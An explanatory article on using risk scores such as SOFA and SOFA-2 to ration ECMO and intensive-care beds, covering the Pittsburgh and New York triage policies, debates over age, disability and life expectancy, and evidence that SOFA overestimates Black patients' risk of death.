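# Using Risk Scores to Ration ECMO and Intensive-Care Beds: The Ethics, and Who Should Decide

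## Scarce life support, and what a risk score tells you

Intensive care is hospital treatment for people whose organs are failing or about to fail, given in small units with their own staff and machines. When more patients need a place than a unit can take, someone has to decide who goes without. Hospitals and governments now base part of that decision on risk scores. A clinician or computer calculates a score from a patient's data to estimate the chance of an outcome, usually death in hospital. The COVID-19 pandemic brought the practice wide attention, though both the shortages and the scores are older. People disagree about how much the scores should count and who should make the final decision.

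### Machines, staff and beds

An intensive-care unit (ICU) offers close monitoring, a high ratio of nurses to patients, and organ support. Organ support includes drugs that maintain blood pressure, dialysis for failing kidneys, and mechanical ventilators, which push oxygen-rich air into the lungs through a tube or a mask. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) can do the work of the lungs, or of both the heart and lungs. A pump draws blood from a large vein and passes it through a membrane that adds oxygen and removes carbon dioxide, and the blood then returns to the body. These treatments keep the patient alive while the lungs heal, an antibiotic works or a donor organ becomes available, but they do not cure the underlying disease.

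A government can stockpile ventilators, but not the nurses and doctors who know how to run them. The supply of ICU beds varies enormously between countries. *ICU admission delays* reports a recommended five to seven ICU beds per 100,000 people for rich countries, and notes that poorer countries often have fewer than two. ECMO is the scarcest kind of support because each patient needs so many staff. Vanderbilt's hospital in Nashville, Tennessee, opened its ECMO centre a year before the pandemic and could take seven patients at most, largely because of staffing, according to WPLN's public radio report *A shortage of high-level life support in Tennessee*. In the late summer of 2021, the unit was getting 10 to 15 calls a day from hospitals looking for a free ECMO bed, KFF Health News reported.

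Whitney Gannon, a nurse practitioner who answered such calls, led a study of what happened to the patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *89% of eligible COVID-19 patients who didn't receive ECMO died* reports that hospitals referred 240 people between January and August 2021, and that 90 of them (37.5%) met the medical criteria. Of those 90, 55 (61.1%) got no ECMO because there was no capacity. Nearly 90% of the 55 died in hospital, compared with 43% of the 35 who received ECMO. Both groups were young and had few other illnesses, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Study shows young, healthy adults died from COVID-19 due to ECMO shortage* (2022). Since the main difference between them was whether ECMO was available, the comparison comes closer than most to showing how much ECMO improved a patient's chance of survival. But it covers only 90 patients at one centre, and they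 were not assigned to treatment at random.

ECMO also takes up staff whom other patients need. *Ethical Lessons from an Intensivist's Perspective* raises this as a question of fairness and says that an overloaded hospital may have grounds to restrict ECMO so that care for everyone else does not get worse.

### The last free bed tonight, and the declared crisis

Most rationing of intensive care happens on ordinary days, when a unit has one free bed, two patients could use it, and a senior doctor decides. In *Influence of ICU-bed availability on ICU admission decisions*, Robert, Coudroy and colleagues (2015) followed 1,602 patients referred to ten French ICUs over 90 days. The units admitted 1,139 straight away and turned down 463. They refused 193 because the unit was full, 148 because the doctor judged them too well to benefit, and 122 because the doctor judged them too sick.

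Whether a patient is judged "too sick" to benefit should depend only on the patient. Yet units that were often full judged 9.0% of referrals too sick, compared with 6.3% in units that usually had space. The difference is small and only just statistically significant, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways. But Robert and colleagues also cite a Canadian study with the same pattern. Among patients refused a place, doctors considered 14.9% too sick when one bed was free and 8.5% when several were. If the effect is real, some everyday rationing is described as medical judgement, and neither the family nor perhaps the doctor knows that the number of free beds played a part.

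Refusal of intensive care harms some patients more than others. In *Causes and Outcomes of Intensive Care Admission Refusals*, an audit of a rural teaching hospital in South Africa, about 47% of refused patients died within seven days, but none of those refused for lack of resources did. The audit attributes this to staff finding nurses and equipment to look after these patients on the ward until a bed came free, but a ward cannot improvise an ECMO circuit in that way.

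Crisis standards of care are rules that a hospital or state adopts when it no longer has the capacity to give everyone ordinary care. They are written down, apply to all patients alike, and take effect only when someone announces that they are in force. The Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences published a three-level guideline for ICU triage during the pandemic, but the Swiss authorities never officially applied it. *Association between critical care occupancy and code status decisions during resource scarcity* attributes this to shortages that differed by region and by month, and to the possible political implications. Doctors at the Swiss hospital in that study continued to make decisions together with patients and families, though they might give priority to patients with more to gain. In much of the world, there is little distinction between ordinary and crisis conditions. *Description of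 a National Initiative to Train and Implement Processes*, on Brazil's public hospitals, describes the lack of ICU beds as a long-lasting reality in most low- and middle-income countries.

Whatever the kind of shortage, *Admission to intensive care* argues that doctors may refuse a patient for lack of resources only after they have exhausted all reasonable efforts to find more, and that they should have records to prove it.

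### SOFA, organ by organ

Much of the debate is about the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which dates from 1996. It rates each of six organ systems from 0 (working normally) to 4 (failing badly), using the worst values of the past 24 hours, so the total runs from 0 to 24. An update, SOFA-2, appeared in October 2025.

This example uses an invented patient with severe pneumonia who is on a ventilator and a drug that raises blood pressure. The original points below follow the thresholds in *The SOFA score*, and the new points follow the thresholds in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

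| Organ system | What staff measure | This patient | SOFA | SOFA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen in the blood relative to oxygen breathed in (above 400 is normal in the original score) | 180, on a ventilator | 3 | 2 |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale, from 3 (unresponsive) to 15 (alert) | 14 before sedation | 1 | 1 |
| Heart and circulation | Blood pressure, and the drugs that support it | Norepinephrine, 0.15 micrograms per kg per minute | 4 | 2 |
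| Liver | Bilirubin in the blood | 1.0 mg/dL | 0 | 0 |
| Clotting | Platelet count | 90,000 per microlitre | 2 | 2 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine in the blood, and urine output | 2.4 mg/dL, normal output | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **12** | **9** |

The same patient scores 12 on the original SOFA and 9 on SOFA-2. Most of the gap comes from the blood-pressure drug. The original gave the full 4 points for any norepinephrine dose above 0.1, which made sense when doctors used such drugs later and more sparingly. SOFA-2 gives 2 points for a low dose and 4 for a high one. The lung thresholds changed too. SOFA-2 also counts treatments that were rare or absent in 1996. High-flow nasal oxygen counts as breathing support, and ECMO scores 4 points for the lungs, plus 4 for the heart if heart failure was the reason for it. Patients who need dialysis get 4 kidney points even where no machine is available. Ranzani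 and colleagues also tested measures of the gut and the immune system but left both out.

Shifts like this patient's are common. Among 289,000 American ICU patients, Ranzani and colleagues found that the SOFA-2 total was the same as the original SOFA total for 49%, higher for 11%, and lower for 40%, typically by three points. Any policy that assigns priority groups by SOFA total would move some patients to a different group after the update, even though their condition had not changed.

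To turn a total score into a risk, someone has to look up what happened to earlier patients with that total. In pooled records from the United States, Italy and France, 1,961 of the 6,067 patients with an original SOFA of 12 died in intensive care (32%), as did 2,369 of the 10,459 with a SOFA-2 of 9 (23%). Both figures are correct for the patient in the table, because each is the death rate in a group and the two versions of the score put the patient in different groups.

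The designers of SOFA did not build it for triage, which means deciding who gets treatment first or at all. *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* (Lobo, Roepke and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original was meant to describe organ failure, not predict it, and Ranzani and colleagues write that they were not trying to compete with existing prognostic scores. The general advice is to score a missing first-day value as 0, so an untested patient looks healthier than one with a full set of results. The data also come only from adults already in an ICU, and Ranzani and colleagues leave the score's use in emergency departments, where much triage takes place, to future research.

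### Two ways for a score to be right

Discrimination, in the statistical sense, is how well a score ranks patients who die above those who survive. Suppose two patients died, with SOFA-2 totals of 12 and 7, and five survived, with totals of 9, 8, 6, 4 and 3. Pairing each death with each survivor gives ten pairs. The 12 is higher than all five survivors' totals and the 7 is higher than three of them, so the score ranks eight of the ten pairs correctly. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is therefore 0.8. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking would give 1.

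In the pooled data, the AUROC was 0.79 for SOFA-2 and 0.77 for the original, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost entirely. The update describes modern treatment better but ranks patients about as well as the old version did. The 0.79 can't be read as the share of hard choices SOFA-2 would get right, because about 60% of the patients behind that figure had a total of 3 or less. Ranking someone with mild trouble in one organ below someone with four organs failing is easy, and the patients who compete for a last bed are more alike than that.

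Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happens. Suppose a score gives ten patients a 30% risk of death each. If three die, it is well calibrated for them; if six die, its estimates were far too low. A score can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. If every risk from a well-calibrated score were halved, the order of the patients would stay the same, and so would the AUROC, but every estimate would be too low. Ranking is what matters when choosing between two patients, but under a rule such as "no ECMO if the chance of survival is below 20%", calibration determines who falls on which side of the line.

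A score can lose its calibration when it is used at another hospital. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis*, studied patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at three American health systems. They trained a prediction model on records from Boston and fitted SOFA-2 and other scores for comparison. At the other two sites, in Georgia and Pennsylvania, every score underestimated risk.

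Zhu and colleagues also compared patients with the same SOFA-2 total, and this result is more troubling for triage. Their model used 43 items of routine data to split these patients into thirds by risk. In Boston, 17.2% of the highest-risk third of patients with a SOFA-2 of 3 died or went to a hospice, compared with 8.5% of the lowest-risk third of those with a SOFA-2 of 11. A rule that gave priority to the lower score would have ranked those two groups in the wrong order.

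### Three patients and one bed

Even a perfect risk score would not settle which goal should guide the allocation of beds. Ethicists have proposed many principles for dividing scarce treatment, and these can favor different patients. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* uses a list of eight by the bioethicist Govind Persad and colleagues: lottery, waiting list, sickest first, youngest first, number of lives saved, prognosis, instrumental value (priority for people whose work saves others) and reciprocity (priority for people who have already given something).

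Suppose Ruth, Daniel and Maria all need the only free bed, and each will die without it. A well-calibrated score has estimated each patient's chance of survival with the bed.

| | Ruth | Daniel | Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 74 | 29 | 52 |
| Chance of survival with the bed | 80% | 60% | 35% |
| Further years of life, if they survive | 10 | 50 | 28 |
| Time left without the bed | Two days | Two days | A few hours |
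| Arrived | First | Last | Second |

If the aim is to save the most lives, Ruth gets the bed, because 80 out of 100 patients like her would leave hospital alive. Saving the most lives is one way to get the most benefit from scarce resources. *Regional differences in triage decisions affect hospital mortality among frail COVID-19 patients* reports that all the European triage guidelines share this broader aim, though each country put it into practice differently. The argument for saving the most lives is that every life counts the same and a bed given to someone who dies anyway has saved nobody. But this approach turns away the people whose health was already worst. It also requires more than a survival estimate. If Ruth would need the bed for three weeks and Daniel for five days, giving it to Daniel might save two or three others after him. And if some of the three could survive on a ward,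 the choice would depend on how much the bed raised each patient's chance of survival, rather than on the chance itself.

Counting years of life instead of lives changes the order. Ruth's expected gain is 80% of 10 years, or 8 years. Maria's is 9.8 and Daniel's is 30. Ruth drops from first to last, though no one's medical facts have changed. *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which sets out an influential 2020 framework by Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues, treats the choice between counting lives and counting years as still open after a hospital has agreed to "maximise benefits".

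Giving priority to the worst off favours Maria, who is closest to death. Emergency departments treat the sickest first, which does little harm there because the others usually get their turn, but when there is only one bed, the others go without. Persad and colleagues reject the sickest-first principle because it ignores prognosis and favours people who are sickest today over people who may be even worse off tomorrow. Other ethicists dispute that. "Worst off" can also mean the person who has lived the fewest years, in which case the bed goes to Daniel.

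Equal chances would mean drawing lots, with one chance in three for each. First come, first served is the more familiar version, and here it picks Ruth only because she reached the hospital first. Persad and colleagues object that waiting lists favour the well-off and invite corruption. Members of the public who joined discussion groups for *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* disliked the lottery when lives were at stake. They preferred first come, first served until they considered that people with better access to a hospital get there sooner.

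These principles use the score's 80%, 60% and 35% differently. Saving the most lives uses the percentages directly, while saving the most life-years combines them with life expectancy, which SOFA does not measure. Treating the sickest first may reverse a severity score, so that the high total that counts against Maria when the aim is to save the most lives gives her priority for the bed. A pure lottery or a queue does not use the score.

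Many policies mix principles. The 2020 recommendations in the *New England Journal of Medicine* called for saving the most lives first and for a lottery between patients with similar prognoses, as *Lottery or Triage?* recounts. Someone therefore has to decide what "similar" means, because patient data cannot supply the cut-off. If 80% and 60% count as similar, Ruth and Daniel draw lots; otherwise, Ruth gets the bed. The wider the bands, the more often beds are assigned by lottery.

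### Who could make the choice

There are five main candidates for who or what decides. The treating clinician can decide at the bedside, as the senior doctors in the French units did. A triage officer, a clinician who is not treating any of the patients, can apply the hospital's rules to all of them. A committee can share the decision among several people, who need not all be doctors. A hospital or legislature can write a fixed rule in advance that determines the order, so that staff only have to fill in the values. Or an algorithm can rank the patients directly from their records, with or without a person who can override it.

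## The 2020 Pittsburgh policy: SOFA points and a triage officer

The best-known American plan for rationing intensive care in the pandemic combines two of these candidates, the triage officer and the fixed rule. Douglas White, a professor of critical care medicine at the University of Pittsburgh, developed it as a model that any hospital could copy. White and Lo (2020) published the 26 March 2020 version, *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency*, as a supplement to an article in the medical journal *JAMA*. According to *How Should We Ethically Allocate Scarce Critical Care Resources During COVID-19 Pandemic?*, a release from the university's own hospital system, UPMC, hundreds of hospitals had adopted the policy or were doing so. The *North Carolina Protocol for Allocating Scarce Inpatient Critical Care Resources* (2020) adapts it, and Massachusetts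 adopted its main features in the state guidelines of 7 April.

A hospital may use the policy only when a regional authority has declared a public health emergency and the hospital's intensive care is overwhelmed, or soon will be, despite every effort to expand it. The policy then applies to every critically ill patient, including those without the pandemic disease.

### From a SOFA score to a place in the queue

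Doctors stabilise the patient first, with a temporary ventilator if necessary. The triage officer should finish the first assessment within 90 minutes. The patient's priority score is the sum of two sets of points, and a lower total means higher priority.

| Points | Short-term survival | Long-term survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SOFA under 6 | |
| 2 | SOFA 6–8 | Major illness that substantially reduces long-term survival |
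| 3 | SOFA 9–11 | |
| 4 | SOFA 12 or more | Severely life-limiting illness, with death likely within a year |

White and Lo's examples of 2-point illnesses in the last column were moderate Alzheimer's disease, cancer with less than ten years' expected survival, and end-stage kidney disease in someone under 75. Their 4-point examples were severe Alzheimer's disease, cancer treated only palliatively, and end-stage kidney disease in someone over 75. Patients with no such illness got no points in this column, so totals ranged from 1 to 8.

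The last column can outweigh the whole SOFA scale. A patient with a SOFA of 3 who will probably die of cancer within a year gets 5 points, and goes after a patient with a SOFA of 15 and no other serious illness, who gets 4. The pneumonia patient would get 4 points for the original SOFA score of 12 and 3 points for the SOFA-2 score of 9.

Hospitals can rank patients by their total or sort them into three colour groups: red (1–3) first, then orange (4–5), then yellow (6–8). White and Lo considered both reasonable. The full scale uses all the information and avoids arbitrary cut-offs, while grouping prevents a one-point difference on a largely untested scale from deciding who gets a bed. Twice a day, hospital leaders and triage officers decide how far down the list they can offer the free beds. Everyone who would qualify for intensive care on an ordinary day stays on the list, so even a yellow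 patient gets a bed if there are enough.

If patients tie, the younger age group goes first (12–40, then 41–60, 61–75 and over 75). White and Lo also recommended priority for people vital to the acute care response, possibly as another tie-breaker. A lottery settles any remaining ties.

White and Lo treat a low total as a sign that the patient will benefit from intensive care, but the points measure prognosis. Someone who would probably survive on a ward can therefore get the same score as someone who would certainly die there. The only safeguard is that patients must meet the usual medical criteria for intensive care before the triage officer scores them.

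### One ventilator, three versions of the policy

Pittsburgh revised the policy several times. To see how much the revisions matter, suppose that Thomas and Helen both need the last ventilator. Thomas is 66, drives a city bus, and lives in one of the poorest neighbourhoods in the state. His SOFA score is 9, and he has no other serious illness. Helen is 58, works from home as an accountant, and has been on dialysis for years. Her SOFA score is 7, 4 points of which come from her kidneys.

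Under the March 2020 version, Thomas gets 3 points for his SOFA score. Helen gets 2 for hers, which already counts her poor kidney function, and another 2 for end-stage kidney disease. Her total is 4, so the ventilator goes to Thomas.

The University of Pittsburgh (2020) issued a revision eight days later, on 3 April. After consulting experts in disability rights and rehabilitation medicine, White removed the list of example illnesses so that staff would not treat it as a blanket judgement. Patients with a life expectancy under five years now received 2 points, and those likely to die within one year received 4. Helen's doctors expect her to live for more than five years, so her total falls to 2 and she gets the ventilator. If they had put her life expectancy at four years, Thomas would have got it.

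The third version is the University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency*, dated 9 April 2021. It gives LAPS2, a score calculated from laboratory results and vital signs, as the example of a good risk predictor, partly because SOFA overestimated Black patients' risk of death. The hospital-survival points depend on the predicted risk of death (under 25%, 25–49%, 50–75% and over 75%). This version drops the 2 points for a life expectancy under five years. Frontline essential workers, including bus drivers and grocery clerks, have one point taken off. So do people from the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods, which staff identify by entering the home address in an online Area Deprivation Index calculator. If Thomas's risk of death is 55% and Helen's is 30%, they start with 3 and 2 points, as before. Thomas then loses two points, which leaves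 him with 1, and goes first.

| Version | Thomas | Helen | Who gets the ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2020 | 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Thomas |
| 3 April 2020 | 3 | 2 | Helen |
| 9 April 2021 | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 | 2 | Thomas |

Thomas and Helen are equally ill in every row, but the rows differ because the policy's goals changed. In March 2020 the aim was to save the most lives and the most years of life. By 2021 it was to save lives while also giving disadvantaged people a fair chance. The University of Pittsburgh justified the deduction for essential workers as something society owes to people who took on a higher risk of infection. The neighbourhood deduction corrects for poorer patients' tendency to arrive at hospital sicker, which would otherwise put them at a disadvantage.

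A hospital that used colour groups could get a different answer. Under both revisions, Thomas and Helen are in the red group, and age breaks the tie. Under the April 2020 version, Helen gets priority because she is in the 41–60 age group and Thomas is in the 61–75 group. The 2021 version has no age groups and favours the younger patient only when the age difference is "significant". It is unclear whether eight years would count. If not, Thomas and Helen draw lots.

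### Why the treating doctor does not choose

White and Lo's *JAMA* article *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds* explains that anyone with a potentially reversible condition who needs a ventilator ordinarily gets one, unless the patient or a surrogate declines. The doctor's duty is to that patient. A rule that aims to save as many people as possible may require the doctor to act against the patient's interests, so White and Lo class triage as public health ethics rather than clinical ethics. They assign the decision to a triage officer instead of the treating doctor, which they expect will make decisions more objective and spare treating doctors some distress.

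Department heads nominate the triage officer, a physician with experience in critical care or emergency medicine, and the chief medical officer approves the choice. If staffing allows, a nurse and an administrator help. The officer can award beds and take them away, but may apply only the principles in the policy. For a new patient, the officer therefore does little more than add up the points. The scoring requires judgement mainly in estimating whether a patient will live another year, which can add 4 points.

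The appeal rules are just as strict. A family that disputes the first decision can argue only that the team made a mistake in the score or the tie-breaker, not that the score is a poor guide for that patient. The team then recalculates. For these patients, the score and the points table nearly determine the decision, and the officer's job is to apply them correctly.

New York's plan separates the roles even more strictly. The *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) update a 2007 draft that other states widely copied. They come from the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law, an advisory body of doctors, lawyers, clergy and academics. The triage officer or committee never meets the patient and works only from data that the treating doctor supplies. This keeps the patient's manner or appearance from influencing the decision, but the decision still depends on numbers from the doctor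 whom the rule was meant to exclude.

The officer first rules out patients with a condition that will cause immediate or near-immediate death even with aggressive treatment, then sorts the rest by SOFA score, and reassesses those on ventilators at fixed times. Red patients, with scores up to about 7, have the highest priority. Yellow patients, with scores from 8 to 11, come next, and blue patients, with scores above 11, get no ventilator while supplies are short. The Task Force defined survival as surviving the present illness, without considering life expectancy after that.

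New York and Pittsburgh can therefore rank the same people in opposite orders. Suppose one patient has a SOFA of 6 and will probably die of cancer within a year, and another has a SOFA of 12 and no other illness. In New York, the first is red and the second is blue. Under the Pittsburgh points, the first gets 6 and is yellow, while the second gets 4 and is orange. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied New York's rules and White and Lo's to past patients. New York's gave 8.9% of them the lowest priority and White and Lo's gave 4.3%, and the two groups were made up of substantially different people.

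Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, found detailed public guidelines for 26 states as of 10 May 2020. Fifteen states used SOFA and three more used a modified form. Fifteen recommended a triage committee, and the other 11 did not address who should decide. None reported testing whether its guideline worked, and none included a plan for the state to check how hospitals used it.

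### Taking a ventilator back

The Pittsburgh policy covers patients who are already on ventilators, including those who were on them before the crisis rules took effect, because a rule that covered only new arrivals would leave every ventilator with whoever came first. Each patient gets a trial of treatment whose length depends on how the disease usually develops. The triage team then looks at the severity score, any new complications and the views of the treating clinicians. Patients who are improving keep the ventilator until the next assessment. If others are waiting, staff withdraw the ventilator from patients who have become substantially worse, after telling them or their families, and provide symptom relief and support instead. The policy has no clear rule for patients who are neither better nor worse.

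New York assesses patients on a fixed timetable, at 48 hours, 120 hours and every 48 hours after that. Patients have to improve to be sure of keeping their ventilators, so even a stable patient can lose one. The triage officer never takes a ventilator from a red patient, and takes one from another patient only if a red patient is waiting. The officer takes it from a blue patient, or from a yellow one if no blue patients are on ventilators, and draws lots if there are several patients in that group.

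This timetable was meant for influenza. Han and Koch (2020), who both worked on the guidelines, compared the 2007 and 2015 versions in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*. They advise against following the timetable strictly for COVID-19, because patients typically needed a ventilator for 10 to 14 days and an assessment at 48 hours would come long before most could show improvement.

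The ethical argument for withdrawing ventilators is that if patients who are very unlikely to survive keep them indefinitely, people with a better chance will die waiting, only because they fell ill later. On this view, refusing a ventilator and removing one are morally equivalent. Many people disagree, because a doctor who removes a ventilator ends a treatment that is keeping someone alive and that the patient and family have come to rely on. Piscitello and colleagues call this principle of equivalence "more unsettled" than the principle of saving the most lives. Of the 26 state guidelines they surveyed, 22 discussed withdrawal, but rarely explained how staff should talk to families or whether the practice was lawful. Colorado allowed withdrawal only after 14 to 21 days.

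White and Lo accept that withdrawal raises heightened moral concern and relies more on clinical judgement than the first decision does, so they provide a fuller appeal. At least three people independent of both the triage team and the treating team hear the case and decide by simple majority, and their decision is final. Appeals still cannot challenge the policy as a whole, and they must be quick enough not to harm the patients who are waiting.

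### The disability complaints

Disability advocates objected to the use of long-term life expectancy and to lists of conditions that exclude patients from ventilators. Piscitello and colleagues counted 11 states with exclusion lists. Depending on the state, these covered conditions such as end-stage organ disease, metastatic cancer, severe dementia and severe, irreversible neurological disease. In some states a person on dialysis could not get a ventilator, even though they might live for years and receive a transplant. Professional guidance from 2014 accepted exclusions on the grounds that they are objective and anyone can read them in advance. White and Lo had already rejected them in their first version, arguing that a points system can serve the same purpose and that a list implies some groups are "not worth saving".

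On 28 March 2020 the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a bulletin on the pandemic. Han and Koch say it was meant to keep institutions from denying resources because of disability or advanced age. On 8 April the office announced an early resolution of a case against Alabama, after the state removed ventilator guidelines that the office called discriminatory. The Florida Bioethics Network was also revising its guidelines in light of the bulletin.

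Disability Rights New York, an advocacy organisation, filed a complaint about New York's guidelines with the same office on 7 April, and the New York Civil Liberties Union (2020) wrote to the office about it on 16 April. Advocates in the state argued that it was unethical and unlawful to exclude whole categories of patients without assessing each person individually. But the Task Force's 2015 revision had already shortened the list, removing dialysis and metastatic cancer, and had explicitly rejected disability as a reason for exclusion. The remaining exclusions were similar to a passage in the Pittsburgh policy, which has no exclusion list but still expects doctors to withhold intensive care from patients who will die almost immediately despite treatment. Even so, Han and Koch suggest that New York might revisit the exclusions.

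New York also differs from Pittsburgh in how it treats people who use a ventilator at home or in a nursing facility. The New York guidelines apply to them only when they go to an acute-care hospital, where they are triaged like anyone else. Han and Koch acknowledge that this may deter these patients from seeking hospital care, but defend it as a balance between protecting vulnerable people and treating everyone who needs a ventilator equally. The 2021 Pittsburgh policy forbids staff to take such a patient's own ventilator to give to someone else.

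Life expectancy was the harder problem for Pittsburgh because it was part of the original design. In March 2020 White and Lo wrote that counting only the patients who leave hospital alive was a "thin conception" of the greatest good. By 2021 the University of Pittsburgh had concluded that ranking patients by long-term life expectancy would be unfair to people with life-shortening disabilities and to those whose lives are shorter because of social inequality. Someone expected to live for three more years now has the same priority as someone expected to live for thirty. Judging by the dates, the federal bulletin probably influenced the earlier revision of April 2020, but in the policy itself the university credits the consultation with disability experts.

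Pittsburgh kept the 4 points for patients who will probably die within a year, and pointed out that US rules for allocating donated lungs also take one-year survival into account. Without the list of illnesses, a clinician must now judge each patient individually. That protects people from being labelled by their illness, but two clinicians may judge the same patient differently, and families have no published standard to check the judgement against. In Maryland, advocates for disabled and older people helped to draft the rules. They met hospital representatives in 2021 and 2022 to agree on a single framework for the state, according to MHECN (2022), Maryland's network of hospital ethics committees.

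### Should the younger patient win a tie?

White and Lo argue that using age as a tie-breaker is fair over a whole life, because everyone should have the chance to be a child, a young adult, middle-aged and old, and a person who dies young has had the least of that chance. In this sense the younger patient is worse off, and the argument does not depend on either person's worth or usefulness to others. The University of Pittsburgh gives the example of a 45-year-old and an 85-year-old with similar scores, and says the bed should go to the 45-year-old.

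New York's Task Force rejected advanced age as a criterion because it discriminates against the elderly. It also considered age redundant, because older people are more likely to have chronic illnesses and any measure of overall health therefore already reflects age to some extent. An older patient may still have a better outlook than a younger one. The Task Force made one exception for children of 17 or under, who may go before adults with equal chances because the public strongly prefers to save children. A lottery decides between adults with equal chances. White and Lo also appeal to public opinion, citing a survey in which most people favoured the younger patient, but they draw the line at a different age.

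Some critics argue that giving priority to the young expresses hostility to older people or devalues their contributions. The 2021 policy calls this a misunderstanding, because the rule considers the opportunities a person has already had. Favouring the young is also consistent with ignoring whether someone has three or thirty years left, because age concerns the years already lived. A 30-year-old with cystic fibrosis, for example, would lose priority if the policy counted life expectancy, but gains it because of their age. The University of Pittsburgh makes this point, and adds that Black and other minority patients were dying of COVID-19 at younger ages than white patients.

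This reply is sound in principle, but it does not address how often the tie-breaker would decide who gets treated. Ties are common in a hospital that uses three colour groups, and the 2020 versions break them by age group before raw score. A 40-year-old with 3 points would therefore go ahead of a 41-year-old with 1 point, although the 41-year-old has a much better SOFA score. A 41-year-old and a 60-year-old would count as the same age. The 2021 version avoids these fixed age cutoffs by requiring a significant age difference, but it leaves the triage officer to decide what is significant. Piscitello and colleagues found that six of the 26 states used age as a first tie-breaker, while five allowed first come, first served.

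### How far hospitals used the plans

Very few hospitals are known to have refused anyone a ventilator under these rules. In July 2020, Han and Koch wrote that no state or health-care facility had officially needed SOFA to allocate ventilators. In Boston, Beth Israel scored patients in case of a shortage, but CIDRAP's *Twice as many Black COVID patients deemed lowest priority* reports that supplies remained adequate and the hospital did not ration them.

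New York City came closer in the spring of 2020, when many of its hospitals nearly ran out of ventilators and seriously considered using the state guidelines, according to *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (2023). In one documented case from that surge, the guidelines' exclusion criteria led to rationing. Exclusion is the first step, so a SOFA score would not have decided that case.

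Alaska and Idaho activated regional crisis standards that explicitly allowed ventilator rationing. Alaska's standards used the same SOFA cut-offs as New York's, and Idaho's had similar cut-offs and timed trials. This allowed hospitals to refuse or withdraw a ventilator based on a patient's score, but it is not evidence that any of them did so.

Patients still went without life support for lack of capacity, as at Vanderbilt's ECMO unit, but mostly outside these plans. Most evidence on how the written rules would perform comes from applying them afterwards to real patients' records. *Simulating crisis triage*, for example, compares New York's rules with a lottery and with first come, first served.

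## SOFA scores and Black patients

The University of Pittsburgh's 2021 policy moved away from SOFA partly because the score overestimated Black patients' risk of death. If that is right, a triage officer who applies the rules perfectly will still give some Black patients too low a priority. Researchers have checked the claim against the records of more than 200,000 American patients. The largest studies found that SOFA does overestimate Black patients' risk, but the size of the error is less certain, and researchers found no disadvantage in some hospitals.

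### How an old kidney problem adds points

Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. The original SOFA gives 1 point from a level of 1.2 mg/dL, 2 points from 2.0, 3 from 3.5 and 4 from 5.0. A high level shows that the kidneys are working badly, but not for how long, so someone whose kidneys began to fail this morning gets the same points as someone with the same level who has lived with damaged kidneys for ten years.

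Suppose Marcus has pneumonia and scores 7 SOFA points before his kidneys are counted. He also has chronic kidney disease, and his creatinine has been 2.5 for years, which adds 2 points and brings him to 9. That lowers his priority from the 6–8 band to the 9–11 band under the 2020 Pittsburgh points, and from red to yellow in New York. A patient with the same pneumonia and healthy kidneys would stay at 7 and go ahead of him.

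This happens to Black Americans more often because chronic kidney disease is more common among them, largely due to higher rates of diabetes and high blood pressure. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) analysed intensive-care records in which 20.4% of Black patients had a history of kidney disease, compared with 11.9% of White patients. Black patients also have higher creatinine on average than White patients whose kidneys work equally well. Doctors used to attribute this to muscle mass, but the evidence for that is weak.

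Some of Marcus's extra points may be justified, since damaged kidneys can make a critical illness harder to survive. We would need to look at death rates to tell whether SOFA gives him too many.

### What the death rates show

Miller and colleagues used 111,885 intensive-care stays at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015, of which 16,688 were by Black patients. Black and White patients had the same median SOFA score, 4, and almost the same share of each group fell in Pittsburgh's top priority band (66.9% and 68.0%). The difference appeared in who survived. These death rates come from the study's counts of patients and deaths:

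| SOFA score | Black patients who died | White patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| 6–7 | 9.4% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 15.5% | 16.6% |
| 9–11 | 26.2% | 23.8% |
| 12–14 | 43.3% | 43.8% |
| 15 or more | 60.6% | 68.6% |

Black patients died less often than White patients in five of the six bands, though most of the gaps are small, and they died more often in the 9–11 band. The gap in the top band grew when Miller and colleagues compared patients within the same hospital, where Black patients in that band had 35% lower odds of death. The study's summary figure of 2% lower odds at the same score can't be compared directly with the 35%, because it comes from a term that multiplies race by the score. The kidney points contributed to the gap, since Black patients had lower odds of death than White patients with the same kidney points. They had higher odds than White patients with the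 same clotting points.

Miller and colleagues counted the Black patients whom the rules would wrongly place in a lower priority band. They did this by raising the cut-offs for Black patients until Black and White patients who qualified for treatment had equal odds of death, which took 2 SOFA points. In a severe shortage, when only the top band is treated, the change would make another 2,601 Black patients eligible, or 15.6% of all Black patients. In a mild shortage, when only the bottom band is refused, it would make another 379 eligible. That is 2.3% of all Black patients, but more than half of the 669 whom the original rules would refuse.

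The 15.6% covers every Black patient with a SOFA of 6 or 7. Of these patients, 9.4% died, compared with 3.8% of White patients in the top band. They qualify for that band only because Black patients with lower scores had such low mortality that the two groups together average 4.0%. White patients with a SOFA of 6 or 7 died slightly more often (11.1%). For borderline patients, then, the unadjusted figures support a correction of less than one SOFA point.

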